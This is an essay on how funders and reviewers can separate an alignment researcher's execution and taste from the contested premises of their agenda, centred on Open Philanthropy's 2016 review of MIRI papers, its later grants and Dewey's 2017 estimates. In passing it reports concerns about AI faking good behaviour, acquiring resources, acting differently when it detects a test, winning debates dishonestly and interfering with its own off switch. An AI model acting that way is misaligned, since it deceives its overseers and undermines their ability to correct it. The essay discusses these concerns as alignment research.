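# Separating a Researcher's Execution Quality from the Worldview Behind Their Alignment Agenda

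## What execution, taste and worldview mean in alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Alignment researchers come from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and other fields, and they disagree about how hard the problem is and what the dangerous systems will look like. Because most of those systems do not exist yet, researchers also have trouble agreeing on what counts as good work.

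Funders, hiring managers and reviewers who judge alignment work are usually presented with an agenda, meaning a connected programme of research problems and an argument for why solving them would help make AI safe. Behind the agenda is a worldview, the set of contested premises that make it look worthwhile to the people pursuing it. One such premise might be that alignment is very hard. Evaluation is awkward when the evaluator thinks a premise is false but must still judge whether the researcher is good. Funders have faced this difficulty with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began technical alignment research early and is pessimistic about the problem. Safety researchers face it whenever they read proposals from a different camp.

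Grantmakers who judge a researcher's competence by whether they agree with the researcher's premises make two kinds of mistake. They reject people whose premises they doubt but who might do excellent work on another problem, and they fund sloppy work because they share its premises.

### Execution quality

Execution quality is how well a researcher carries out the work they have chosen. It includes sound proofs, clean experiments, honest claims and steady progress. It seems easy to judge from outside, because someone who thinks a whole agenda is misguided can still check a proof line by line or notice that the results don't support the claims in an abstract.

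How easy this is depends on the kind of work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), argued that alignment research is much easier to evaluate when people can check it through experiments or formal methods. He was considering which research to hand over to AI systems, but the point applies equally to a human reviewing another human. If the work is an informal argument about what goals a superintelligent system would end up with, the reviewer has no experiment to rerun and must judge the argument by reasoning from their own premises.

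Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making long associated with MIRI, falls somewhere in between. A reviewer can verify the theorems, but the dispute is often about whether the definitions capture anything about real AI systems. Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment theorists and others launched in 2026, said in its founding post that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

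### Research taste

Research taste is the judgement that guides a researcher's choice of problems, experiments and explanations before results are in. *Research Taste*, an entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the community site LessWrong, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers "towards productive lines of inquiry". This definition is hard to apply because two people who expect different futures will disagree about which lines of inquiry are productive.

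Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models) at Google DeepMind, gave a much broader account in 2025. In it, taste covers every open-ended decision in a project where the right answer is not obvious at the time. Choosing a problem is only the most visible of these decisions. During exploration, taste is the sense for which experiments will teach the most and whether an odd result is an insight or a distraction. In the understanding stage, it means designing experiments that cleanly separate hypotheses and spotting the confounder that would spoil them. In communication and distillation, it means finding the claim that is both true and worth communicating among messy findings.

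These differ in how much they depend on a view about future AI, though Nanda did not sort them that way. Problem selection depends on such a view heavily. Understanding hardly does, because whether an experiment isolates its variable has nothing to do with how AI later develops. Communication depends on it only slightly more, until a researcher claims that a result matters for superintelligence.

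Exploration draws on both scientific judgement and worldview. Suppose a team notices that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. The team needs ordinary scientific judgement to work out whether the effect is real, but deciding to spend the next six months on it depends on whether they believe a quirk of this year's model is evidence about much stronger ones.

Nanda's ingredients of taste divide the same way. Intuition and technical knowledge of the domain depend little on forecasts, while a strategic picture of the field depends on them more heavily. Nanda's own picture consists largely of asking which work would lead to better outcomes from advanced AI. The remaining ingredient is conviction, the belief in a direction that keeps a researcher going through months of bad results. Nanda considers it useful but dangerous, because people generally acquire conviction well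 before they acquire accurate intuitions.

Nanda likens learning taste to training a neural network on very little data. Researchers get feedback on their choice of experiment within hours or days, but on their choice of problem only after months or years. In alignment it may take longer still, because whether the problem mattered depends on systems that nobody has built. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, extends this to the whole field, arguing that both empirical and theoretical plans have to generalise to a world where the critical feedback is missing. An evaluator therefore has a decent track record for judging the parts of taste that need no forecast, but very little evidence about the part that does.

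Execution and taste are also hard to tell apart after the fact. When a project fails, Nanda advises asking whether the cause was luck, execution or a fundamental error of judgement. The researcher often cannot tell, and a reviewer who sees only the paper is even less able to.

Researchers disagree about how much taste matters. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his field spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions based on taste. He suggested that AI systems that lack taste could try a great many things, including ones a better judge would skip, and people could filter the results. Resolution plans to organise itself around the taste of its human researchers because it thinks models do not yet have as much taste as the best people. These positions are less opposed than they look, since decisions that take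 little time can still have large consequences. But a hiring manager who leaned towards Leike's view would give more weight to a candidate's engineering output, while one who leaned towards Resolution's would give more weight to the candidate's choice of questions.

### Three disputed premises

Much of the disagreement between alignment camps comes from different views on how hard alignment is, whether findings about current models apply to later ones, and how useful theory is.

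Researchers often describe how hard they expect alignment to be using a scale drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in computer science, to impossible. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but that the reasons for expecting difficulty have mostly not been tested. People can still read what the models do and see when it is wrong, and the misbehaviour found so far has been easy to detect. Hubinger's largest worry is heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which could reward a system for acquiring resources and faking good behaviour. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25%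 chance of being catastrophic, and nearly two years later thought the field had not yet meaningfully encountered it.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso took the other side the same month, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025). Garriga-Alonso sees AI systems as really nice and somewhat naive, and concludes, with some stated doubt, that getting AI to do what people intend is "basically happening". The classic story was that training on imperfect measures of success would give these systems values alien to ours.

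Leike is closer to the optimists but is not one of them. The main evidence in *Alignment is not solved* comes from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot over six months of 2025, and fairly simple changes to training reduced one worrying class of behaviour to about zero. Leike also says that this was alignment "on easy mode", and that overseeing systems whose actions people cannot follow is unsolved. Hubinger makes nearly the same point. The two work at the same company, and Hubinger thanked Leike for comments on the essay. Both accept the results but disagree about how much reassurance to take from them.

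The difficulty of alignment may also depend on how much effort the world puts into it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. On that view, any estimate of the difficulty is incomplete without an assumed level of effort.

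The second dispute is over how much reassurance to take from today's models. Continuity is the premise that AI capabilities grow without a sudden break, so that lessons from current systems carry over to later ones. Much of prosaic alignment, research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning, relies on this premise. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, defended it in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book named in that title, hold that the central difficulty is crossing a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could.

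Barak answers that capabilities have grown exponentially but smoothly, with different skills passing human level at different times. He argues that if models were developing a tendency to secretly pursue their own goals, developers would see larger and larger failures along the way. Developers would miss these signs only if successive generations of models hid their intentions perfectly while remaining imperfect at everything else.

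The first reply under the essay is evidently from Yudkowsky, who accepts that capabilities grow smoothly but denies that this helps. He argues that people can observe and learn from failures at first, but later a failure would kill them, and a method has to work in both situations even if the change between them is gradual. This is a good objection, and it shows that someone can accept the continuity argument's claim that capabilities grow smoothly without accepting its inference that lessons carry over.

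Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, has a version of the worry that does not require a takeover. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving predicted a "phase shift" once models surpass the people supervising them, and used the board game Go as an analogy. A program that trains only against a fixed, weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A model that learns from human judges it has outgrown might similarly learn tricks that work only on those judges. Barak would presumably say that developers can see this happening and correct it, and so far they often have. Current evidence cannot settle whether they can still do so when they no longer understand the work they are grading.

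The third premise concerns theory. Irving argues that experiments on today's models study the wrong systems, whereas a mathematical model can represent the superhuman case directly, if crudely. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but concedes that its proofs will concern toy settings and that an empirical test could always add confidence. Irving says the AI companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. Irving adds that they may be right, and that the field should pursue both theory and experiments.

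On the other side, Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that progress in alignment will take repeated rounds of experiment rather than one clever idea. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest early funder, goes further and expects the vast majority of the technical work that reduces the risk of AI takeover to be empirical, whether measured by hours or by credit. Cotra is also sceptical of most alignment theory.

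One of Irving's own examples fits poorly with a pure version of either position. It concerns debate, a training method in which two AI models argue and a judge picks the winner. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea by having people argue over physics problems before a judge who lacked the relevant background. Barnes found several flaws in the rules and fixed all but one, which still has no good solution. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither side could locate the error in it. Barnes discovered this problem by experiment, but it is also easy to state in theory, and the theory gives a reason to expect it in any method that relies on models to explain their own work.

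Researchers who share one of these premises may differ on others, so an evaluator cannot tell which agenda a researcher will favour just from their view on continuity. Leike and Barak both expect continuous progress. Leike infers from this that a human-level automated alignment researcher is in sight and should take on much of the remaining work. Barak rejected that plan in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), and a year later gave as one reason that AI will be doing higher-stakes work in the meantime.

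### Conditional evaluation and premise evaluation

There are two different things an evaluator can do with an agenda. Conditional evaluation means judging the work as if its own premises were true. Premise evaluation means judging how likely the premises are to be true. A simple formula keeps them apart:

expected value = p × q × v

Here p is the probability the evaluator assigns to the premises, q is the chance that this researcher succeeds if the premises hold, and v is the payoff from success. Conditional evaluation estimates q and v, and premise evaluation estimates p.

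Suppose two grantmakers, Ada and Bruno, read the same proposal. Both think the researcher is strong, so they set q at 0.2, which is high for an ambitious problem, and both set v at 100 units. Ada gives the premises a credence of 0.5, and Bruno gives them 0.05. Multiplying the three numbers gives Ada a total of 10 and Bruno a total of 1, a tenfold difference even though they agree about the researcher's skill.

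Greater skill wouldn't close the gap either. Even if glowing references convinced Bruno that the researcher would certainly succeed given the premises, raising q to 1, his total would reach only 5. Changing his mind about the premises could close the gap. The total alone also doesn't show why a grantmaker rejected the proposal. A third grantmaker, Chandra, might share Ada's credence of 0.5 but think the researcher weak, with q at 0.02, and so reach the same total as Bruno, 1. The applicant should draw opposite lessons from these two rejections, because Bruno's low total comes from his doubts about the premises and Chandra's from her doubts about the researcher.

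A tenfold gap can arise from several milder differences rather than a clash of worldviews. If the agenda needs three independent premises, and Ada gives each a probability of 0.8 while Bruno gives each 0.37, the probability that all three hold is about 0.51 for Ada and 0.05 for Bruno, though neither finds any single premise absurd. Real premises are rarely independent (people who think alignment is very hard also tend to doubt continuity), so multiplying the probabilities exaggerates the effect, but differences over several premises still compound.

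The formula also omits the value that work often has even when its premises are false. Resolution predicts that some of the deep ideas in agent foundations will find uses on top of existing language models, whether or not the original long-term goals are met. If the work is worth 5 units when its premises are false, Ada's total becomes 12.5 and Bruno's 5.75, and the tenfold gap shrinks to about twofold. For an evaluator who doubts an agenda, these side benefits can make up most of the case for funding it.

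People mix the two kinds of evaluation without saying so. Cotra has said that, among alignment researchers who share her view of the high-level problem, she tends to be more excited about those running machine learning experiments than those doing theory. She is comparing researchers who share one part of her worldview, but her opinion of them still depends on another part, her view of how valuable theory is.

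### Problem choice depends on credence

The example assumed that Ada and Bruno could agree on q. But q depends partly on the researcher's taste, which includes the choice of problem, and whether that choice was good depends on p.

Bruno counts the same disagreement twice if he marks down a researcher's judgement only because he rejects the premise of their work. Say the researcher has spent four years on a question that Bruno thinks probably does not matter, so he concludes that they have poor judgement and cuts q from 0.2 to 0.1. His total falls to 0.5, and the gap with Ada doubles to twentyfold.

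The cut is sometimes fair, for example when a researcher holds the premise because they never engaged with the obvious objections to it, or when they could not name any result that would change their mind. Barak similarly complains that no empirical progress seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's position, since all of it would come from the "before" period. One commenter on Barak's essay did name results that would shift their expectations, including near-zero failure rates on safety tests and a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. How someone came to a premise, and what they would accept as evidence against it, is some evidence of the judgement they will bring to the next experiment or lemma. But Bruno has to decide which objections were obvious, and with a credence of 0.05 he will find more of them obvious than Ada does.

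## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was in much the same position as Bruno. It doubted MIRI's premises and had to decide whether to fund MIRI's researchers anyway. MIRI had started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, spent years mostly writing and speaking about the dangers of AI, and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Open Philanthropy found that research especially hard to evaluate, because it often fell outside any academic subfield and few people clearly had the background to assess it. Its staff therefore designed a review to assess the work's quality separately from its relevance, and this is still the clearest attempt by a funder to do so.

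MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too much computation to settle. The fifth was about reflection, the problem of building a system that can reason reliably about systems like itself. The sample was not representative of MIRI's work because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to see what an extra hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was advising it on the review.

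The other technical advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of the four advisers read each paper. The outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, did not see the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. The next year, Dewey published his own credences in MIRI's assumptions.

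### Three questions and a set of forecasts

Before the reviews went out, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, emailed MIRI to explain what he would ask. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces the exchange. Outside reviewers would judge technical merit: whether the arguments were reasonable and the results novel, difficult and significant. Beckstead defined significance as helping people understand reasoning under limited computation, and he explicitly excluded AI risk. The advisers would judge progress on MIRI's agenda, "holding aside what they think of the merit" of that agenda. They would also judge importance, meaning how much it would help with AI risk to get more results like these, and here they could take the agenda's merit into account.

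In terms of the formula p × q × v, the questions about technical merit and progress call for a conditional evaluation, and the question about importance covers the whole product. The form the advisers filled in, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), is divided the same way. Advisers first said whether they thought the obstacle MIRI was worried about was real, and then how much the paper did to address it, "assuming the obstacle is real".

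Beckstead also asked for forecasts. Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, gave a probability for each verdict on each question. These are the forecasts for two of the papers:

| Paper | Question | Bad | Meh | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uniform Coherence" | Technical merit (outside reviewers) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| "Uniform Coherence" | Progress (advisers) | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| "Uniform Coherence" | Importance (advisers) | 45% | 35% | 20% |
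| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Technical merit (outside reviewers) | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Progress (advisers) | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Importance (advisers) | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The forecasts for progress and importance concern the same advisers reading the same paper. For "Uniform Coherence", the chance of a "good" rating falls from 45% for progress to 20% for importance, where the advisers can count their doubts about the agenda, and the chance of a "bad" rating triples. Soares evidently thought that sceptics could give MIRI credit for progress on a problem they did not think worth solving.

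However, he predicted that the advisers would be somewhat uncomfortable with the progress question, because all of them except Christiano would feel they did not really understand why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. This is a limit on conditional evaluation. An adviser can suppose that logical uncertainty matters and still not know which part of the problem is the hard part, and without knowing that, they can't say whether a paper has made progress on it.

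Soares also warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers and would probably change them on reflection. They are evidence of what MIRI's director thought, and he turned out to be partly wrong.

### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy found that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative.

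Both the advisers and the outside reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one paper a notable exception. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have got substantially further. The comparison covers only the reviewed papers, which came disproportionately from newer staff, so it is a poor estimate of what MIRI as a whole could do. It is still a low rating for work that MIRI itself had selected as noteworthy.

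On relevance, the advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. Their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers used deep learning to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years. That condition looks more likely to hold now than in 2016, because deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI since then.

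The advisers did not all agree. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that a deeper understanding of the problem might explain this, but it might also be because people who spend years on a subject are usually the ones who found it promising to begin with.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, stood out. It addresses a problem facing a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot prove that a successor using the same logic will reason soundly. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a workaround in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. Each version accepts proofs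 from a slightly weaker one, so a program that starts with a strong enough assumption about very large sets can get through any chosen number of updates.

Soares had given this paper only a 10% chance of being judged "good" by an outside reviewer. But the reviewer called it exceptionally well written, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

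Both advisers who read the paper doubted that the obstacle was real. One of them expected practical AI systems to judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do, which would make the logical difficulty irrelevant. But when asked to assume the obstacle was real, this adviser called the paper "a meaningful step forward". Overall they rated it about as promising as other AI safety research. They considered its assumptions moderately less plausible than those behind some other work (a low p), but the case for its relevance given those assumptions significantly stronger (a high q × v).

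The other adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of and agreed that it advanced a natural approach to the problem. They still rated it less promising than usual, and the first reason they gave was "I don’t think we live in a world where this is an issue".

A clash of worldviews doesn't explain all of MIRI's low marks. The advisers' published reviews of two other papers were negative even on the conditional question, which comes close to judging the work on MIRI's own premises. These papers were "Uniform Coherence", which MIRI had by then renamed "Inductive Coherence", and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays". The reviewer of the second paper wrote that its results hardly addressed the obstacle at all, even supposing the obstacle was real.

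Neither paper explained how it bore on AI safety. The adviser who read "Inductive Coherence" gave no answer when asked how MIRI connected it to AI risk, and the adviser who read the paper on delays offered to "speculate". Soares more or less accepted some of those speculations but replied that they did not capture his core reason for caring about the problem. So the advisers may have been measuring progress towards a goal that was not quite MIRI's. MIRI is partly to blame, since its authors could have stated the goal in the papers.

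### Gaps in a proof and doubts about a target

Soares replied to 24 comments from the reviews. Some concern faults that anyone with the right training could confirm, and the clearest case is Lemma 7 of the paper on delays. That paper is about a forecaster that finds out whether it was right only after a delay, and the delays can grow without limit. This setup models the prediction of computations that take longer and longer to run. The paper gives an algorithm and argues that its predictions converge to those of an optimal forecaster, provided one is among the algorithm's candidates.

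An outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends:

- The proof needs certain observations to carry no extra information about what comes next. But they come from a sequence whose length is itself random, so seeing one of them can reveal that the sequence went on at least that long.
- The proof puts a random number into an inequality that holds only for fixed numbers. The reviewer gave an extreme case. If the threshold is the very quantity in question, the quantity is certain to reach it, yet the inequality would give that a probability below 1.
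- The authors asserted without proof that a sequence of variables forms a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the past only through the one just before it.

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications about the dependence between observations and about the Markov chain. Soares did not mention the random threshold in his reply, though the reviewer had already suggested a fix for it.

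Readers can follow this exchange without an opinion about superintelligence, and both sides applied the same standard. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. The reviewer did not quite call it incorrect, but said that the validity of the results "cannot be established" and that considerable effort could probably fix the proof. The adviser who read the same paper called its technical quality reasonable and did not mention these gaps, so the reviewer, a specialist with no stake in the agenda, was the better judge here.

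The outside specialists disagreed on some points. Beckstead's team had asked how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. The reviewer who found the gaps thought a junior professor or postdoc with the right background would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument. The other outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could do it in "a day or two". They also disagreed about novelty. One believed no earlier paper had considered unbounded delays, and the other cited a 2013 theorem that already allowed them. Neither disagreement concerned AI risk, so reviews of execution can be noisy even when worldview plays no part.

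Other complaints depend much more on the premises. The adviser who read "Inductive Coherence" objected that it was asymptotic, meaning it describes what a system will eventually do given enough time, and wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably in the time it has. Their example of good research was double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common way to train AI systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this and has improved the performance of real systems.

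Soares agreed that such research was worth doing, but thought the machine learning community was well placed to do it without MIRI. He guessed that the real dispute was over whether AI research needed a change as large as the move from hand-written expert systems to deep learning, and whether dedicated researchers could bring one about. Someone who believes both has a reason to start with idealised reasoners, but a guarantee about infinite time will seem of little use to anyone who doesn't.

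An outside reviewer made a related complaint that is harder for MIRI to set aside, because the reviewer accepts that MIRI's question is a good one. The paper on delays is about reasoners that lack computing power, but its solution assumes unlimited computing power, which the reviewer called "intriguing if not self-defeating". Soares answered a similar point about "Inductive Coherence", whose algorithm has a running time that grows doubly exponentially, by saying that existing ideal theories of induction cannot be computed at all, so any computable method is progress. Theory often does advance this way, but his answer doesn't indicate how many further steps separate the method from anything usable.

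The complaint that MIRI ignored standard simplifications falls between these cases. The paper on delays draws on online learning, a subfield of machine learning that has established ways of handling late feedback. The adviser could not tell whether the proof was unusually complicated because the result required it or because the authors did not know the literature. Soares had predicted this complaint. He accepted that the paper skipped the usual simplifications, but said that most of them would break the link to the problem MIRI wanted to solve.

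Taken alone, that reply could excuse almost any departure from normal practice, but part of the dispute could be checked. An outside reviewer asked why MIRI had not simply used exponentially weighted averaging, which blends the candidate forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that it fails on an example in the paper, where one flip of a fair coin decides a whole run of outcomes. Whenever the coin lands heads, the method finishes the run almost certain of heads. A specialist can verify this without caring about MIRI's goals, which matter only for judging whether this awkward version of the problem was worth solving. Soares also admitted that the paper's notation was stranger than it needed to be, because its authors were not "natives to this subfield".

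### Would real progress look obvious?

Before the reviews began, Yudkowsky made an argument that, if correct, would make the reviewers' verdict on difficulty nearly worthless. He argued that techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, about three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Where MIRI's current solution looked hard, he took this as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around".

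Yudkowsky's example of progress was utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's idea for addressing the danger that an AI will interfere with its own off switch. The original proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky thought anyone who understood why was far ahead of someone who had only joked about the danger.

Many good ideas do look obvious afterwards, but so does trivial work. Soares's forecasts give a rough sense of how much a lukewarm review should count. Suppose that outsiders rate worthwhile papers of this kind "good" 20% of the time, as he forecast for "Uniform Coherence", and worthless ones "good" 5% of the time. A funder who starts at even odds that a paper is worthwhile should drop only to about 46% after a "meh" or a "bad", but rise to 80% after a "good". The 5% is an assumption, but with any similar numbers, a lukewarm review should change a funder's estimate much less than a good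 one.

Even if Yudkowsky's claim is right, a faulty proof would still count against the work. So would a badly posed problem, which outsiders can judge, because he said that most of the benefit comes from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open". Several reviewers could not see why MIRI had chosen these problems or these definitions, which by Yudkowsky's own standard is a worse result than failing to impress them. MIRI also cannot consistently dismiss reviewers who found its work too easy while taking much comfort from the one who found the HOL paper hard.

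Soares wrote that choosing which questions to pursue was largely a matter of mathematical intuition, and that such intuitions are very difficult to pass on. He hoped outsiders could judge them more objectively as MIRI built up a record of solving its problems or failing to. This is a reasonable test of research taste, but it was of little help to a funder who had to decide that year.

### The two disagreements behind the gap

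Soares agreed with the reviews that, by default, people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and those of the advisers. He was much more pessimistic than they were about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of transformative AI comes first.

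MIRI's agenda depends on his being right about both. If alignment is manageable without a principled understanding, the theory is unnecessary. If research cannot change the kind of AI that developers build, the theory may be necessary but will go unused. An adviser who doubted either point would have a good reason to prefer other work, however able MIRI's researchers were.

This account attributes most of the gap to p. It is plausible as an explanation of priorities, but it does not explain why the advisers gave low marks for progress even when they assumed the obstacle was real. Soares acknowledged elsewhere in his replies that people also disagreed about how well MIRI was executing its approach. An adviser who came to share his view on both points would presumably have wanted more research of this kind, but might still have thought the papers needed to be better.

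### The grants and logical induction

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Instead, it gave $500,000 for one year and said it could see a case for any annual figure between zero and $1.5 million. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

Many of the reasons for the grant had little to do with the five papers. Open Philanthropy wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem and to compensate its senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. It also thought its own technical verdict might be wrong. It counted MIRI's unusual pessimism in MIRI's favour, because it thought the field would benefit from having some people concentrating on how standard approaches could go wrong. A funder can therefore doubt a premise and still want to pay someone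 to work from it, which the formula does not account for because it values each agenda in isolation.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in October 2017 with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. It had expected to wait longer, and gave two main reasons for moving early. It had made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement, and it had received a very positive review of logical induction, the result that had been confidential the year before.

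Logical induction addresses a flaw in applying ordinary probability theory to mathematics. Under that theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners who have not computed the digit cannot do this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the requirement with a weaker one. It treats a reasoner's probability for a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The probabilities are acceptable if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time.

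Garrabrant and colleagues showed that this single criterion implies many properties that people had wanted separately. A reasoner that satisfies it learns to give about a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7, if there is no efficient way to predict the digits. It often recognises patterns among mathematical truths long before it could prove the individual cases, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Its guarantees are again asymptotic, and they called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

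The result is good evidence of skill. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, called the paper sophisticated and hoped that mathematicians, computer scientists and economists would give it the attention it deserved. He based his praise on an old puzzle about betting on unproved conjectures and did not mention AI risk. A reader could still reject the puzzle itself. Matt Leifer, commenting under Aaronson's post, argued that rationality forbids only bets that a person believes are certain to lose, so mathematicians who are unsure of a theorem are not irrational.

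Logical induction is also evidence about the research taste behind the earlier papers. Soares had told reviewers that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays was particularly compelling alone, and that he counted them as one result. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relationships between statements, and the paper on delays gave a way to learn statistical patterns among them, but the simple methods for the two turned out to be incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. An adviser had noticed this tension in 2016 and could imagine it leading to something more exciting. Reviewers who judged each paper separately had little chance of seeing it, so some of what looked like weak output was a sensible choice of problem that had not yet produced a strong result.

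None of this settled whether the agenda's premises were right. The adviser who thought asymptotic guarantees were the wrong target in 2016 could say the same about logical induction. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) emphasises the funder's more favourable view of MIRI's technical output. Open Philanthropy did hold that view, but it was still sceptical of the research's value, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had raised its opinion of the researchers considerably while keeping most of its doubts about the agenda.

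Critics objected that a grant more than seven times the size of the first rested on one anonymous expert. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. It said that at least one of its close advisers considered the reviewer outstanding, as did the machine learning community generally. It also said that it would not normally make such a grant on this basis alone, and that the review mattered because it added to the case from 2016. The reviewer's credentials are sensible criteria for choosing someone to judge execution, since none requires sharing MIRI's worldview.

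A funder should weigh one such review by how many people it asked. On the numbers used earlier, a single "good" moves a funder from even odds to 80%. If nine equally qualified and independent reviewers had been unimpressed by the same work, the figure would fall to about 46%. The outside reviewers from 2016 never saw the logical induction paper, so their opinions do not count against it. But Open Philanthropy did not say how many other experts had read the paper by 2017.

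The critics' stronger objection is that Open Philanthropy did not publish the 2017 review. Readers of the 2016 reviews can compare an adviser's opinion of a paper with the same adviser's opinion of its premises, but they cannot tell whether the 2017 expert was praising the mathematics, the agenda or both. Open Philanthropy (2019) later added $2,652,500 over two years, this time through a separate committee.

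## Daniel Dewey's 2017 estimate of MIRI's assumptions

Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) gave numerical estimates for the assumptions behind MIRI's research, three months before Open Philanthropy made its second grant to MIRI. The 2016 review had mostly assessed the quality of the papers, while Dewey asked how likely such work was to matter even if it went well. This makes his write-up an unusually clear public example of evaluating a research agenda's premises. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disagreed with his draft, sometimes with one another, and he thought it very likely that he had got some things wrong. He published it so that people outside that circle could correct him.

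MIRI calls the core of its agent foundations research "highly reliable agent design." This part aims for a complete and principled theory. Besides logical uncertainty and reflection, the agenda covers how an AI should form beliefs about a physical world that contains it, and how it should make decisions when other agents can copy or predict it.

### The argument in four steps

Dewey often came away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of why it thought this work was necessary. He and his colleagues tried writing down detailed arguments, but these neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture MIRI's views. So Dewey fell back on a simpler case, which he worded with Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy:

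1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, developers will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor design mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Developers who lack such a description will therefore probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and the right way to avoid this is to understand deeply what they are building.

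This is an argument for basic science and doesn't depend on any particular failure that MIRI foresees. Dewey thought basic science had an outstanding record of uncovering truths nobody could have predicted, and his examples included Faraday, Maxwell and Turing.

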